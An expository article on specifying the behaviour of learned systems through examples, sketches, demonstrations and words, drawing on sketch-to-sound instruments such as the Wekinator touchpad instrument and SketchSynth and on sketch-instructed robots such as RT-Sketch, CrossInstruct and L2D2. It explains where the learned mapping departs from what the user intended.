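# Specifying what a learned system should do with examples and sketches, and where it departs from what the user meant

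## What it means to specify behaviour by example

Specifying behaviour by example means showing a computer system some cases of what it should do and leaving it to work out the rest, instead of writing rules that cover every case. The cases can be drawings, demonstrations of a task, gestures matched with sounds, or worked questions and answers in a language model's prompt. Such a system is called a learned system because its behaviour comes from fitting data. It can handle every case the user showed it and still do something the user didn't mean on a new one.

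*Building Sketch-to-Sound Mapping with Unsupervised Feature Extraction and Interactive Machine Learning* (Zheng, Del Sette and colleagues, 2024) describes an electronic instrument made of a touchpad, a knob and a button connected to music software. The musician draws a shape on the touchpad, sets eight sliders to produce the sound that shape should have, and presses the button to store the drawing and the slider positions as a pair. After storing a few pairs, the musician trains the instrument, and each new drawing then moves the sliders. Suppose the stored shapes are a circle and a zigzag. The musician has given no sound for a spiral, or for a zigzag with gentler corners, but expects the instrument to respond sensibly to both.

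The *intended mapping*, written f*, is the relation between inputs and outputs that the user wants, whether or not they could write it down. For an input x, here a drawing, f*(x) is the output the user wants for it, here a sound. An *example* is one pair (x, f*(x)), and the user supplies a finite set of them:

(x₁, f*(x₁)), (x₂, f*(x₂)), …, (xₙ, f*(xₙ))

A learner, a procedure that turns data into a function, then produces the *learned mapping* f, which is the function the instrument computes. A *departure* is an input on which f gives an output the user did not mean, unless the difference is too small to hear.

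Writing f* as a single fixed function is a simplification. Fiebrink, who wrote the Wekinator, the learning software inside the touchpad instrument, notes in *Interactive Machine Learning for Music* that instrument designers rarely know at the start exactly what mapping they want, and find out by playing with versions of it. Some of them look for surprises. Fiebrink and Caramiaux (2016), in *The Machine Learning Algorithm as Creative Musical Tool*, report that composers would record a few gestures and sounds at the extremes of what they had in mind, train on those, and then look for new sounds between and beyond them. Zheng, Xambó Sedó and Bryan-Kinns (2024), in *A Mapping Strategy for Interacting with Latent Audio Synthesis Using Artistic Materials*, tried the sketch controller on a model that generates organ sounds, and found that jumping quickly from short lines to full circles produced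 interesting noises. An accidental sound like this is still a departure when it happens, since no one meant it, but if the musician then records it as a new example, f* changes to include it.

### From examples to a function

Supervised learning methods build a function from inputs paired with outputs. Fiebrink (2011), in *Real-time Human Interaction with Supervised Learning Algorithms for Music Composition and Performance*, calls the collection of pairs the training set and the process of building the function training. A small example from her later overview illustrates this. Given the inputs 4, −11 and 13 with the outputs 5, −10 and 14, a learner may produce the function "output = input + 1", which returns 21 for the input 20. Other functions also fit those three pairs, so which one is produced depends on the learner as well as the examples.

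Learning algorithms work on numbers, so someone has to decide how to turn a drawing or a gesture into numbers. Each number is a *feature*, a simple measurement of the raw material, such as the pitch of a recording or the position of a hand. If the features leave out something the user cares about, more training cannot recover it.

A task is *classification* if the output is one of a fixed set of labels, and *regression* if it is a number on a continuous scale. Fiebrink and Caramiaux illustrate the difference with a musician who moves her hand in front of a camera. With classification, one hand position plays A sharp, another plays F, and any new position plays one of these two notes, depending on which side of a boundary it falls. With regression, the pitch slides from one note to the other as the hand moves. The touchpad instrument uses eight small neural networks (functions with many adjustable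 numbers) for regression, one for each slider.

Drawings are awkward to measure by hand. The touchpad instrument shrinks each one to a picture of 64 by 64 pixels, or 4,096 points, and another network compresses the picture to 32 numbers. These numbers are a *latent representation*, a compressed description that keeps enough to rebuild the drawing approximately. Zheng and colleagues trained this network on a collection of sketches without labels, which is called *unsupervised* learning, so the musician doesn't have to define features. However, nobody chose what the 32 numbers stand for, and two drawings that look quite different to the musician may have similar numbers.

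*Generalisation* is the ability to produce reasonable outputs for inputs outside the training set. It is the reason for training the instrument, since a lookup table could replay the stored pairs. Reasonable outputs are harder to define when the mapping is *cross-modal*, with its input in one medium and its output in another, as in drawing to sound or text to sound. Dzwonczyk and Cella (2025), in *Unsupervised Text-to-Sound Mapping via Embedding Space Alignment*, convert a string of text into a series of sounds from a given collection by finding a mapping between the features of a ready-made text model and those of a ready-made sound model. A triangle doesn't determine its sound in the way a photograph of a face determines whose face it is, so the person using the system has to supply the standard.

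### Where meaning gets lost

The user's meaning can be lost when they choose examples, when the system learns a mapping from those examples, and when that mapping is later used.

People share some associations between shape and sound, but these don't make it easy to turn an intention into examples. In the 1920s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler found that people match the invented word "takete" with jagged shapes and "maluma" with round ones. Löbbers, Barthet and Fazekas (2021), in *Sketching sounds*, looked for similar agreement in free drawing. They played ten sounds, twice each, to 28 people, who drew what they heard with a single colour and no eraser. On average, sharp, rough and hard sounds produced more acute angles than warm or deep ones. Single drawings were much harder to interpret, because a lone line might represent a sound's simplicity or trace how its loudness rises and falls.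 Some participants found it hard to keep to one scheme, and one complained that there were "too many things to consider", including brightness and aggressiveness. Löbbers and colleagues found agreement by averaging over all participants, but they point out that an instrument has to work from one person's drawing at a time. A musician may have a good reason for pairing a line with a soft tone, but the system receives only the line and the tone, without the reason.

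The next loss would occur even with examples that were clear to any human observer, because the learner has to fill in everything between them, and how it does so depends on its design. Fiebrink and Caramiaux describe several ways in which this matters:

- Many learners ignore time. A neural network that maps a body pose to a sound will give the same sound for that pose however the performer moves through it. That suits someone who wants the computer to behave like an acoustic instrument. It fails someone who wants to conduct, since a conductor expects the same movement to bring out different sounds at different points in a piece.
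- Many learners treat the make-up of the training set as a forecast of what they will meet later. A composer who knows this can record extra examples of the gestures that matter most. A composer who doesn't, and records one gesture over and over because it is comfortable, has shifted the result by accident.
- Some learners have a setting, *regularisation*, that controls how closely f follows the training set. A high setting gives smooth boundaries between classes, possibly at the cost of misclassifying some of the user's own examples. A low one gives jagged boundaries, and a steady movement of the hand may then cross the same boundary twice.

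A musician who has never heard of regularisation has no opinion about how to set it, yet it affects what the instrument plays.

Later use can bring further losses, even if f has not changed since the user approved it. A gesture classifier may start making mistakes when the performer's wrist is slightly rotated or the light is worse, and Fiebrink warns that a model built from one person's movements may fail unexpectedly for other people. Users' purposes also change. In *AI as mediator between composers, sound designers, and creative media producers*, Löbbers, Barthet and Fazekas (2023) discuss SketchSynth, their program for turning sketches into sound, which aims for associations that hold for everyone. They concede that these associations may be too broad to convey a sound in enough detail, and that users' needs are likely to change between projects or even during one. They suggest a "briefing"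 stage in which the user adjusts the tool before starting, for instance by limiting it to mechanical sounds for an electric car.

The remedy depends on which of these losses has occurred. Recording more examples may well correct a misplaced boundary, but it does little for a musician whose drawings follow a different scheme each day, or for one whose features never captured what she was listening for.

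### Why people specify by example anyway

When a programmer writes the mapping as explicit rules, no learner fills in the behaviour between examples, and Fiebrink and Caramiaux accept that such rules give complete control. But people can often recognise what they want without being able to state it as a rule. Fiebrink gives the example of a violin teacher who explains how to move the bow arm by demonstrating it, without equations and often without words. Michelle Nagai, a composer who worked with the Wekinator, compared using it to writing for the cello by sitting down with a cello and trying things out.

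The same difficulty comes up between people. Löbbers and colleagues observe that filmmakers and choreographers who commission music can have strong opinions about it but lack the vocabulary to explain them. A composer's own terms don't help much, since a phrase like "a piece in the Lydian mode" means nothing to most clients. In practice, clients and composers play each other existing recordings, which is a way of specifying by example.

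Sometimes a rule exists in principle but is too intricate to write. People recognise faces easily, but a programmer coding that ability by hand would have to work out how thousands of pixel values relate to a person's identity, despite changes in haircut and lighting. Collecting labelled photographs is far less work. Nagai's own instrument, the MARtLET, is a wearable piece of tree bark with 28 light sensors that control up to 15 settings of a synthesiser. Few musicians would want to write a function from 28 noisy numbers to 15 others, and even fewer would want to rewrite it each time they changed their minds.

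Specifying behaviour by example depends heavily on the user's ability to recognise a good result. Fiebrink recommends building a mapping interactively only when the user understands the behaviour they want, can demonstrate it, and can tell when the model has got it wrong. Without that last ability, the user cannot correct the model when it departs from what they meant.

### Origins

Instructing computers by showing them what to do goes back to the 1970s. Smith, in *Pygmalion*, recalls how his system of that name, completed in 1975, introduced programming by demonstration, in which the user shows the machine a procedure instead of describing it in a programming language. Halbert, in *SmallStar*, describes adding the same facility to a simulation of the Xerox Star office computer between 1980 and 1984. These systems did not try to infer a general rule from what they recorded, so they could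 not guess wrong. Systems that do infer rules took longer to reach ordinary users. Michael Lee, Adrian Freed and David Wessel proposed neural networks for linking gestures to sound in 1991, but training was slow and they did not release a tool for others to use. Fails and Olsen (2003), in *Interactive machine learning*, let people build image classifiers by painting on pictures, looking at the result and correcting it. People often credit them with the term "interactive machine learning", although Ware, Frank and colleagues (2000) had already used it in the title of their own paper, *Interactive machine learning*. Fiebrink, Trueman and Cook (2009), in *A Meta-Instrument for Interactive, On-the-Fly Machine Learning*, brought the approach to musicians with the Wekinator, which people have since downloaded more than 50,000 times. With large language models, users can also put a few worked cases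 in a prompt, as they have routinely done since OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. These *in-context examples* steer the model's answers without changing its weights, the numbers set during training.

### A toy instrument

Thirty-two unnamed numbers are too many to reason about on paper, so this section uses a toy instrument that keeps little of the real one except its structure. Each sketch has two features, both ranging from 0 to 1. Its *jaggedness* is 0 for a smooth curve and 1 for a line that is all sharp corners. Its *ink density* is 0 for a nearly empty canvas and 1 for a canvas that the strokes fill completely. The output is one number, the *brightness* of a sound, which is higher when more of the sound's energy lies in the high frequencies. A cymbal is bright, and a bass drum heard through a wall is dull. The task is regression, and each example pairs a sketch's two numbers with the brightness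 the musician wants for it.

Jaggedness is a natural choice because people drew sharp angles for sharp sounds. Ink density is a cruder invention, but it is related to the number of strokes in a sketch and how often they cross, both of which Löbbers and colleagues found to correlate strongly with the properties of a sound. The toy instrument cannot distinguish a star from a scribble if the two have the same jaggedness and density, so an intention that depends on that difference is lost before any learning starts. The advantage of using two measures is that every sketch becomes a point in a square, with jaggedness along one side and ink density up the other, and each example fixes the brightness the musician wants at one of those points.

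## Choosing between sketches, demonstrations, paired examples and words

Before the musician with the toy instrument records anything, she has to choose how to show what she wants, and each medium leaves out something different. She could store pairs of sketches and brightness values, or type "jagged shapes should sound brighter". If she had only imagined a sound, she could draw it and hope that the system associates the drawing with the same sound. If she were teaching a robot arm instead of a synthesiser, she could steer the arm through the task.

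### What each medium carries

A sentence can cover every case at once. The musician's remark about jagged shapes applies to the whole square of possible sketches, which no short list of pairs can do. Words can also express counts and exceptions, which are hard to draw. They are weaker at specifying amounts. The musician's sentence fits an instrument whose brightness rises from 0.1 to 0.9 with jaggedness, but it fits one whose brightness rises from 0.50 to 0.52 equally well. Typing is easy until the user needs precision. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2025) describe a robot that takes a hand-drawn picture as its instruction, which they built partly because precise language is tiresome. Someone who asks a household robot to put the cutlery, a napkin and a plate on the table has not said where the fork goes. Sundaresan and colleagues point out that specifying this takes either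 measurements in centimetres or a series of corrections while the robot works.

Paired examples have the opposite strengths. A stored pair specifies an amount exactly, but only at one point of the square. The user also has to produce both halves of the pair. On the touchpad instrument, that means setting eight sliders by ear for each drawing, so musicians can store only sounds they can make. However, pairs need no prior agreement about what a drawing means, because a musician can make circles mean harsh noise by pairing the two.

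A demonstration is a performance of the task itself, and it includes order, timing and rotation, which a still picture lacks. It doesn't show which parts of the performance mattered, because a path the person happened to take looks the same as one they insisted on. It is also the most laborious medium. *L2D2* (Mehta, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of teaching a robot arm to scoop cereal. If the arm must handle different bowl positions, the teacher has to move the bowl, reset the arm and repeat the scoop for each one.

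Sketches are quick to make and show where things go relative to each other. Unlike a photograph of the finished scene, a sketch also lets the user leave things out. How much it leaves open depends on how it is used. On the touchpad instrument, the musician defines what each sketch means. When a sketch represents the wanted result, the system must already have a way to interpret it. SketchSynth is designed to interpret every user's drawings using the same associations between shape and sound, but people only partly share such associations.

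### How far a drawing carries a sound

Löbbers and Fazekas (2022), in *Seeing Sounds, Hearing Shapes*, tested this by having people interpret the sketches. They had 82 visitors to two online exhibitions play a ten-round online game. In each round, a player heard one sound, saw four sketches by the same person, and tried to pick the one that person had drawn for the sound. The sketches came from eleven participants in the 2021 study by Löbbers and colleagues. They chose participants who had not drawn instruments, letters or icons, so players had to rely on abstract shapes.

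Players chose correctly in 307 of 820 rounds (37.4%). Guessing would produce 205 correct answers (25%), give or take about 12. The paper's chi-square value, 99,509.11, looks implausible for a sample of this size, but the counts alone show that the drawings conveyed some information. Strangers still misread them in more than three rounds out of five.

Players matched noise correctly 49 times out of 82 and piano 47 times. They correctly matched a texture called String Grains only 22 times and a synthesised tone called Telephonic 18 times, when chance would give about 20. Löbbers and Fazekas suggest that the sketches captured the range from noisy and complex to calm and simple especially well, which would explain why noise and piano did best. They conclude that drawings can distinguish sounds that differ a lot, but don't convey finer differences in timbre well, the quality that distinguishes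 two sounds of the same pitch and loudness.

The three wrong sketches in each round belonged to sounds at increasing distances from the one playing. Löbbers and Fazekas expected players who missed the right answer to choose the nearest, but players chose the nearest 153 times, the middle one 148 times and the most distant one 212 times. They may have looked for the odd one out when the other three sketches resembled each other. Much of the gap also comes from one sound, String Grains, for which 43 of the 82 people who heard it picked the drawing for noise. Without that sound, the three totals are 140, 144 and 169. In both cases, errors did not cluster on the most similar sound, so a designer can't assume that a misread drawing will produce a sound close to the intended one.

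Part of the difficulty is that people use the same blank canvas for different kinds of picture. In the 2021 study, six people who had not taken part in the drawing sorted its 560 sketches into groups, and a clustering of their answers gave five categories:

- chaotic or jagged shapes (172 sketches)
- radiating shapes, such as spirals and bursts (126)
- lines (120)
- objects or scenes (86)
- grains, meaning small repeated marks (56)

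Musicians drew lines more often than non-musicians, who drew more objects and scenes. Löbbers and colleagues think some of the musicians' lines represent waveforms or loudness curves. Participants were more likely to draw an object for a piano note than for noise, presumably because people can picture a piano. A system that treats every drawing as an impression of texture will misinterpret both the loudness curve and the picture of a piano.

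Sketches are also less useful when someone draws nearly every sound the same way, because the reader has little to tell the sounds apart. Löbbers and Fazekas found that when people drew more radiating shapes, their sketches were harder to read, with a rank correlation of −0.71 across the eleven participants. Radiating shapes were also spread more evenly over the ten sounds than any other category of shape.

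Löbbers and Fazekas propose two remedies. The first is to give users guidelines for drawing different qualities of sound. They note that players did better in similar studies where one artist had made the pictures for the purpose. The second is to adjust a general model to each user's style, but this requires collecting paired examples from that user, which is the work that drawing was supposed to save.

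### Adding speech to a sketch

Designers often talk while they sketch. *When Drawing Is Not Enough* (Shi, Herremans and Choo, 2026) tests whether this talk helps a model work out what a drawing is for. Eleven designers each spent 30 minutes sketching ideas for toasters on a tablet while talking, then wrote short summaries of what they had intended. The dataset, TalkSketchD, contains 58 sketches with their speech transcripts and summaries.

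Shi and colleagues gave each sketch to an image generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, once alone and once with a transcript of the designer's speech, and asked for a realistic toaster. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared both pictures with the designer's written summary and scored them from 1 to 7. The median score was 2 from the sketch alone and 7 with speech added, for overall fit as well as for form, function and the experience of using the toaster. One designer wanted a toaster that spreads toppings automatically. The generator put the toppings in jars beside the machine when it had only the sketch, but built compartments for them into the toaster when it also had the transcript.

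Speech also introduced transcription errors, which Shi and colleagues left uncorrected because a real system would have to work from such transcripts. One designer described a monster-shaped toaster with three lights, and the transcript had "tree" instead of "three". The picture had the monster features and the three lights, but it also had tree-like scenery that the designer had neither asked for nor sketched.

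The jump from 2 to 7 probably overstates what speech would do for a designer. The same family of models made and scored the pictures, and no human rated them, so the result is subject to the weaknesses of AI judges. The scoring model also compared the pictures with a written summary, which may favour those made with help from words. The experiment shows that these sketches were poor instructions by themselves. Because it had no condition with speech alone, it can't show how much they added once the designer had spoken.

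### Drawing instructions for a robot

Robots are a harder test because anyone can see whether a cup ended up in the right place. Of three recent systems that use drawings, one uses a picture of the finished scene, another uses marks on a photograph, and the third uses a path for the arm to follow.

The robot in *RT-Sketch* works from a picture of the finished scene. To train it, Sundaresan and colleagues needed drawings matched with robot movements, but their 80,000 recorded demonstrations included no drawings. They drew 500 by hand, used these to adapt a network that turns camera images into line drawings, and ran the network on the last frame of every recording. They also mixed in coloured drawings, automatically detected edges and plain photographs so that the robot would learn to handle different levels of detail.

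They compared this robot with two others that had learned from the same recordings. One, RT-1, took sentences as instructions, and the other took a photograph of the goal. The paper reports how far, in pixels, objects ended up from their intended positions, and ratings from 1 to 7 by 62 people who did not know the system, but it does not give success rates. On ordinary tasks such as opening a drawer or moving one object near another, the three robots did about equally well, with one exception described below.

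Differences appeared when the scene was cluttered or the sentence was ambiguous. With five to nine irrelevant objects on the counter, the average error was 4.78 pixels for sketches and 7.95 for photographs. The robot got stuck repeating its attempts in 67% of runs with photographs and 13% of runs with sketches. With ambiguous sentences, such as an instruction to move the apple near the orange when there were several oranges, the error was 4.45 pixels for sketches and 8.03 for sentences. Some of these sentences used phrases that RT-1 had not met in training, such as "left apple", so this comparison measures gaps in RT-1's vocabulary as well as the ambiguity of language.

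More detail in the drawing helped up to a point. When the task was to move one object near another, the average error was 7.21 pixels with freehand sketches and 3.49 with line drawings traced over the camera image, and adding colour reduced it only to 3.45. Each average comes from five trials, but ratings also rose, from about 4 for freehand sketches to nearly 7 for traced ones. *RT-Sketch* reports no significant drop in performance in a later test with 30 drawings by six other people. Those people also traced, so the test is only weak evidence of how well the robot would handle their freehand sketches.

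CrossInstruct, the system in *Cross-Modal Instructions for Robot Motion Generation* (Barron, Dong and colleagues, 2025), lets the user write as well as draw. The user marks up one picture of a scene with arrows, curves and handwritten notes. OpenAI's o3, a large model that takes both images and text, uses this picture as an in-context example. It then receives two camera views of a new scene and lists the points that matter, such as a handle or the rim of a hoop. A smaller model finds the exact pixel for each, the large model draws a path on both views, and the program computes a three-dimensional path from where the two cameras' lines of sight meet.

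Barron and colleagues tested eight simulated tasks, each with one marked-up picture and 20 new arrangements. For comparison, they also ran the tasks without the smaller pointing model.

| Task | CrossInstruct | Without the pointing model |
|---|---|---|
| Put rubbish in bin | 100% | 0% |
| Lift numbered block | 95% | 0% |
| Push button | 95% | 30% |
| Basketball in hoop | 90% | 0% |
| Close drawer | 90% | 45% |
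| Slide block to target | 90% | 20% |
| Pull out a Jenga block | 55% | 0% |
| Put square block on peg | 25% | 20% |

Both columns use the same drawings and notes, so the gap between them comes from locating things precisely, not from the medium. Barron and colleagues also trained robots by trial and error without any instructions, and the best of these beat CrossInstruct only at closing the drawer, with 95%. None of the comparisons used words alone or marks alone. One of the real-robot trials, which the paper describes without success rates, hints at why the mixture is useful. The robot had to saw along a line, and the user drew the line and wrote "3x" for three strokes. Three overlapping drawn strokes would have been harder to read.

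L2D2 also starts from a picture of the workspace, but the user draws the path the robot's hand should take, adds rotations with sliders, and marks where the gripper opens and closes. The software moves the objects around in the picture to make new scenes, so the user can draw new examples without rearranging the real objects.

A path on a flat picture has no depth. Let x and y be a point's position across the camera's view, and z its distance from the camera. The picture records only

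(f₁ · x/z, f₂ · y/z),

where f₁ and f₂ are constants of the lens, so many points in the room land on the same pixel. Mehta and colleagues measure the loss as the share of the arm's range of positions that lies along the camera's line of sight:

loss = Var(z) / (Var(x) + Var(y) + Var(z)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the arm moved only in a plane facing the camera, the loss would be 0. If it moved equally in all directions, the loss would be one third. They place the camera to make this number as small as possible, and then train a network to estimate the missing depth.

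Drawings also don't show how objects respond. Users draw the gripper's path but not the cube moving with it, so a robot trained on the path alone may continue to the basket after failing to pick up the cube. Mehta and colleagues address this by having the user physically correct the robot a few times.

Mehta and colleagues tested L2D2, which combines drawings with physical demonstrations, on lifting a cube and on pushing a bowl to the centre of a table. Expert users gave either 60 demonstrations with a joystick, or 50 drawings and 10 physical demonstrations. Success rates for L2D2 and the joystick method did not differ significantly, but with only ten test runs per task, a real difference could go undetected. L2D2 did significantly better than drawings alone. It also beat the ten physical demonstrations alone at lifting the cube, where positions varied more. For a longer table-setting task,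 Mehta and colleagues again report no significant difference, but they print a t value of 11.37 beside a p-value of 0.441, and these can't both be right.

The evidence on time and effort is firmer. In a study with 12 people new to the drawing tools, users made about 20 drawings in the time it took to give 10 physical demonstrations, and they reported less effort. Eight of the 12 preferred drawing to the joystick. The study also included two other ways of recovering depth: asking users for the height of points along the path, and having them draw the path again from a second camera. Users found giving heights confusing, and their two drawings often didn't line up. Both methods had significantly lower success rates than L2D2, so asking people directly for the missing information can work worse than getting it from a few demonstrations.

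### Two ways to misread a drawing

A drawing contains both intended and accidental strokes, with nothing on the canvas to distinguish them. A system can treat an accidental stroke as a requirement or an intended detail as noise.

In the *RT-Sketch* experiments, the robot sometimes followed a drawing's inaccuracies instead of what the user meant. Sundaresan and colleagues assumed that users' drawings would contain no stray scribbles or invented objects, which is reasonable for an experiment but may not hold in an ordinary kitchen. Even without scribbles, the robot sometimes opened the wrong drawer when a freehand drawing had the scale or perspective slightly off. In another run it kept nudging a bag of crisps that was already well placed, apparently to match the drawing more closely, and left the bag at a worse angle. The network that made the training drawings also occasionally added details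 that weren't in the scene, and Sundaresan and colleagues suspect that this is why the robot sometimes moved the wrong object to the right place.

The opposite error explains the exception among the ordinary tasks, which was standing a can upright. The drawing showed the can upright, and that was the whole point of the task, but the robot usually put the can in the right position without standing it up. RT-1, which was given the instruction in words, did stand cans up but placed them less accurately, with an error of 7.84 pixels compared with 5.08 for the robot given drawings.

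Correcting slips in a sketch tends to remove some details the user intended. When Löbbers and colleagues prepared their sound sketches for analysis, they joined two strokes if one began within five pixels of where another ended. This repairs a line broken by a slip of the finger, but it also erases small deliberate gaps. That changes the number of strokes, which was one of the features that correlated most strongly with the sounds. A smaller threshold would keep more deliberate gaps, but also more slips. No threshold is right for every drawing, because the same gap can be a slip in one and deliberate in another. Drawing the shape several times should help, since slips tend to vary while intended details mostly recur.

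### Grounds for choosing or combining

It makes sense to start with the part of the intention that would be worst to get wrong, and to choose a medium that specifies it clearly. Drawings work well for positions, and words for counts or conditions. A demonstration is usually worth the effort for timing and contact with objects. Paired examples are safer if the user's associations are personal, as a musician's often are, because the results with strangers' sketches give little reason to expect a drawing alone to convey what the user meant.

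How well a medium works also depends on the system's training in it. "Left apple" is clear to a person, but RT-1 could make little use of it. Results from one model may not hold for a newer one, so someone choosing between words and drawings for a particular robot should try a few of each.

Combining media works best when each supplies something the other lacks. L2D2 gets variety from drawings, which are easy to make, and accuracy from a few demonstrations, which take more effort. Similarly, the word "upright" would have added what the drawing of the can didn't convey. But a second medium can also introduce new mistakes, as the toaster among the trees shows. A system that takes both speech and sketches should at least show the user its transcript before acting on it.

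The learner also limits the choice. The touchpad instrument can't accept a sentence about jagged shapes, because its networks learn only from stored pairs. If the musician wants brightness to rise with jaggedness, she has to record several sketches from smooth to jagged and pair each one with a slightly brighter sound than the last.

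## Building a mapping from one medium to another

Software has to turn each of the musician's sketches, which range from smooth to jagged, into numbers. It then fits a function from those numbers to the brightness values she stored, and passes the function's output to a synthesiser. She plays the instrument, changes the examples where she dislikes the sound, and trains it again.

### The loop in the Wekinator

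The Wekinator runs between two other programs. One measures what the musician is doing and sends the measurements as a list of numbers, many times a second. The Wekinator computes its outputs from that list and sends them to the other program, which makes the sound. Both connections use Open Sound Control, a format for passing numbers between music programs, so the Wekinator works with a camera, a glove or a touchpad.

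Once the musician has recorded some examples, she picks a learning algorithm. For regression, the Wekinator offers neural networks, linear regression (a straight line, or its equivalent for several inputs) and polynomial regression (a curve). For classification, it offers several methods:

- *k-nearest neighbours* gives a new input the commonest label among the stored examples closest to it.
- *Decision trees* apply a series of yes-or-no tests to the features.
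- *AdaBoost* combines many crude classifiers by a weighted vote.
- *Support vector machines* place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.
- *Naive Bayes* treats each feature as separate evidence for a label.

It also has *dynamic time warping*, which compares a whole movement with stored movements and allows for differences in speed.

Training a regression model means adjusting its internal numbers, w, to make the total squared error on the examples small:

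error(w) = (f_w(x₁) − y₁)² + … + (f_w(xₙ) − yₙ)²,

where yᵢ is the output the musician stored for input xᵢ. Suppose she stores three sketches on the toy instrument, with jaggedness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and gives them brightness 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If she keeps ink density constant and uses linear regression on jaggedness, the line

brightness = 4/3 × jaggedness − 1/6

passes through all three points. A new sketch with jaggedness 0.35 gets a brightness of 0.3, which seems reasonable. A sketch with jaggedness 0.95 gets 1.1, which the synthesiser can't play because its brightness control stops at 1. The usual solution is to *clamp* the output, replacing anything above 1 with 1 and anything below 0 with 0. As a result, every sketch above 0.875 sounds equally bright and every sketch below 0.125 equally dull. These two flat stretches cover a quarter of the jaggedness scale, and the musician never asked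 for them. She can remove them by recording pairs at both ends of the scale and switching to a learner that can bend.

She'll probably discover the flat stretches by playing. Fiebrink and Caramiaux explain that when a gesture produces the wrong sound, the user can record more examples of that gesture with the right sound and retrain. This works only if training takes a few seconds, so that the user doesn't lose track of what they were doing. For use on stage, the Wekinator has a control that lets musicians shorten training by accepting a less accurate model. Fiebrink, Cook and Trueman studied how users decide that a model is good enough in 2011.

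Unlike the toy instrument, an instrument with several outputs can produce combinations of slider settings that the musician never heard while recording, because each slider has its own model and follows its own curve between the stored examples.

### Measuring a drawing directly

The loop assumes that something has already turned the drawing into numbers. The simplest way is for a designer to choose the measurements. Löbbers and Fazekas (2023), in *SketchSynth*, describe a version of their program that runs in a web browser and takes most of its features straight from the list of points in the drawing. In their demonstration, they connected these features to a synthesiser and its effects:

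| Measurement | What it controlled |
|---|---|
| Width of the sketch | How far the sound spreads between the speakers |
| Height of the sketch | Amount of deep bass |
| Horizontal position | Left or right placement |
| Number of strokes | Strength of the echo, giving a grainier texture |
| Total length | Volume |
| Drawing speed | Rate of a sweeping effect that makes the sound jittery |

The advantage is that a musician can understand each connection and change it if it doesn't suit her. Most of the connections follow research on the associations people make, but Löbbers and Fazekas made volume depend on length for practical reasons, and the volume reaches its maximum after only ten points.

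Designers can include only the features they think of and can measure reliably. Corners would be an obvious feature for sound, since people draw sharper angles for sharper sounds. Löbbers and Fazekas built a corner detector, but it wasn't reliable enough for the demonstration, so they left out one of the best-supported associations. Sketches also fade from the canvas, and the measurements keep changing as they fade, even when nobody is drawing, which makes it hard to change the sound suddenly. Drawing speed gave the most immediate control because it depends only on the last few points drawn.

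### Training a classifier on labelled sketches

Some qualities are easy to see in a drawing but hard to calculate from its points. People can usually tell a noisy-looking scribble from a calm line, and a classifier can learn the difference from labelled sketches. An earlier prototype of SketchSynth, also from 2023, used this method. Its makers compared a *convolutional* neural network, which looks for patterns in the finished picture, with a *recurrent* one, which processes the drawing as a sequence. Both were over 84% accurate at recognising the sound characters they had learned.

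The classifier predicted what kind of sound the user wanted, and the program picked a matching sound from a collection that people had already described in words, sound by sound. The sounds came from an FM synthesiser, which makes complex tones by using one wave to rapidly vary the frequency of another. In the evaluation, 62 people drew sketches in response to prompts and rated the sounds they got back. Their ratings were significantly above the baseline for only some prompts.

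The makers suspect the link between the classifier's output and the synthesiser, which they can single out because the design keeps recognition and sound selection separate. The classifier did well on its own task, so classification errors alone are unlikely to explain the weak ratings. The remaining step matches drawings classified as "noisy" with FM sounds labelled "noisy". The word may mean different things for drawings and sounds, or the collection may lack a convincing sound for some of the prompts. To find out, someone could play the selected sounds to new listeners without showing them any drawings. If the listeners don't hear the "noisy" sounds as noisy, the fault is in the collection or its labels.

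The later browser version doesn't use the collection. It has two classifiers, one for noisy versus calm drawings and one for thick versus thin, and connects their outputs directly to the synthesiser's settings. A higher noisiness score moves the tone from a sine wave, the plainest tone, towards a triangle wave, which is slightly buzzier. A triangle wave is still a steady, pitched tone, so even a drawing that the classifier scores as completely noisy doesn't produce noise through this connection. Löbbers and Fazekas present the mapping as a suggestion that users can change, and say that the program still needs evaluation with potential users.

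The training labels are another limitation. Löbbers and Fazekas report that people's drawings seem to agree more when people follow an instruction such as "draw a noisy sound" than when they draw a sound they hear. The classifiers learned from drawings made for such instructions, so they may do worse for a musician who draws a particular sound she imagines without first putting it into words.

### Compressing drawings without labels

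The touchpad instrument uses neither chosen measurements nor labels. To get its 32 numbers, Zheng and colleagues trained a *variational autoencoder*, which is a pair of networks. The *encoder* produces the numbers, one for every 128 pixels on average, and the *decoder* tries to draw the picture again from them. In general form, training reduces the sum

loss = rebuilding error + β × KL(q(z|x) ‖ N(0, I)).

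Here x is the drawing and z its 32 numbers. The encoder produces a small cloud of possible values, q(z|x), instead of a single point. The KL term measures how far this cloud departs from N(0, I), a standard bell curve in every dimension, and β sets the weight of that term. Because the decoder has to rebuild the drawing from any point in the cloud, nearby points come to represent similar drawings. This lets a small change on the canvas cause a small change in sound.

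The definition of rebuilding error affects what the 32 numbers preserve. Comparing pictures pixel by pixel works poorly for line drawings, because a slight shift in a thin line changes many pixels but hardly changes how it looks. Zheng and colleagues instead compared the internal representations of the pictures in VGG19, a ready-made image-recognition network, to get differences closer to those people see. They trained on sketches collected by Löbbers and colleagues, with random rotations and shifts added for variety. They chose 32 numbers because using fewer reduced the quality.

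In performance, the instrument uses only the encoder. It subtracts the numbers for an empty canvas from those for the current drawing, so a blank touchpad always gives 32 zeros. The knob sets how long a drawing stays on the canvas. The encoder can process up to 20 pictures a second on a laptop graphics card. The Wekinator turns each set of 32 numbers into eight slider positions. The program clamps these between 0 and 1 and sends them to Ableton Live, a music production program, where the musician can connect each slider to whatever she likes.

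The training objective determines what information the 32 numbers contain, and it rewards rebuilding pictures, not distinguishing sounds. The decoder needs a circle's position to redraw it in the right place, so moving the circle to a corner probably changes some of the 32 numbers. A musician who considers it the same circle may therefore get a different sound. Two finished circles drawn in opposite directions look identical, so the encoder can't distinguish them even if the direction was what the musician meant to convey.

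Zheng and colleagues evaluated the instrument only through two compositions that the first author wrote and performed. These show that someone who knows the system well can make music with it, but not how often a drawing produced the sound the performer meant, or how well the instrument would work for other musicians.

### A shared mapping or a personal one

SketchSynth builds on 2,692 sketches from 178 people, while the touchpad instrument learns its sounds from a few pairs recorded by one musician. A shared mapping works immediately and lets people explore sounds they couldn't have produced themselves. An audience may also be able to follow the link between drawing and sound. But a shared mapping depends on how closely the user's associations match other people's, and strangers in the guessing game misread each other's sound sketches most of the time. A personal mapping can follow any association,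 but the musician has to record the pairs and keep to her own scheme.

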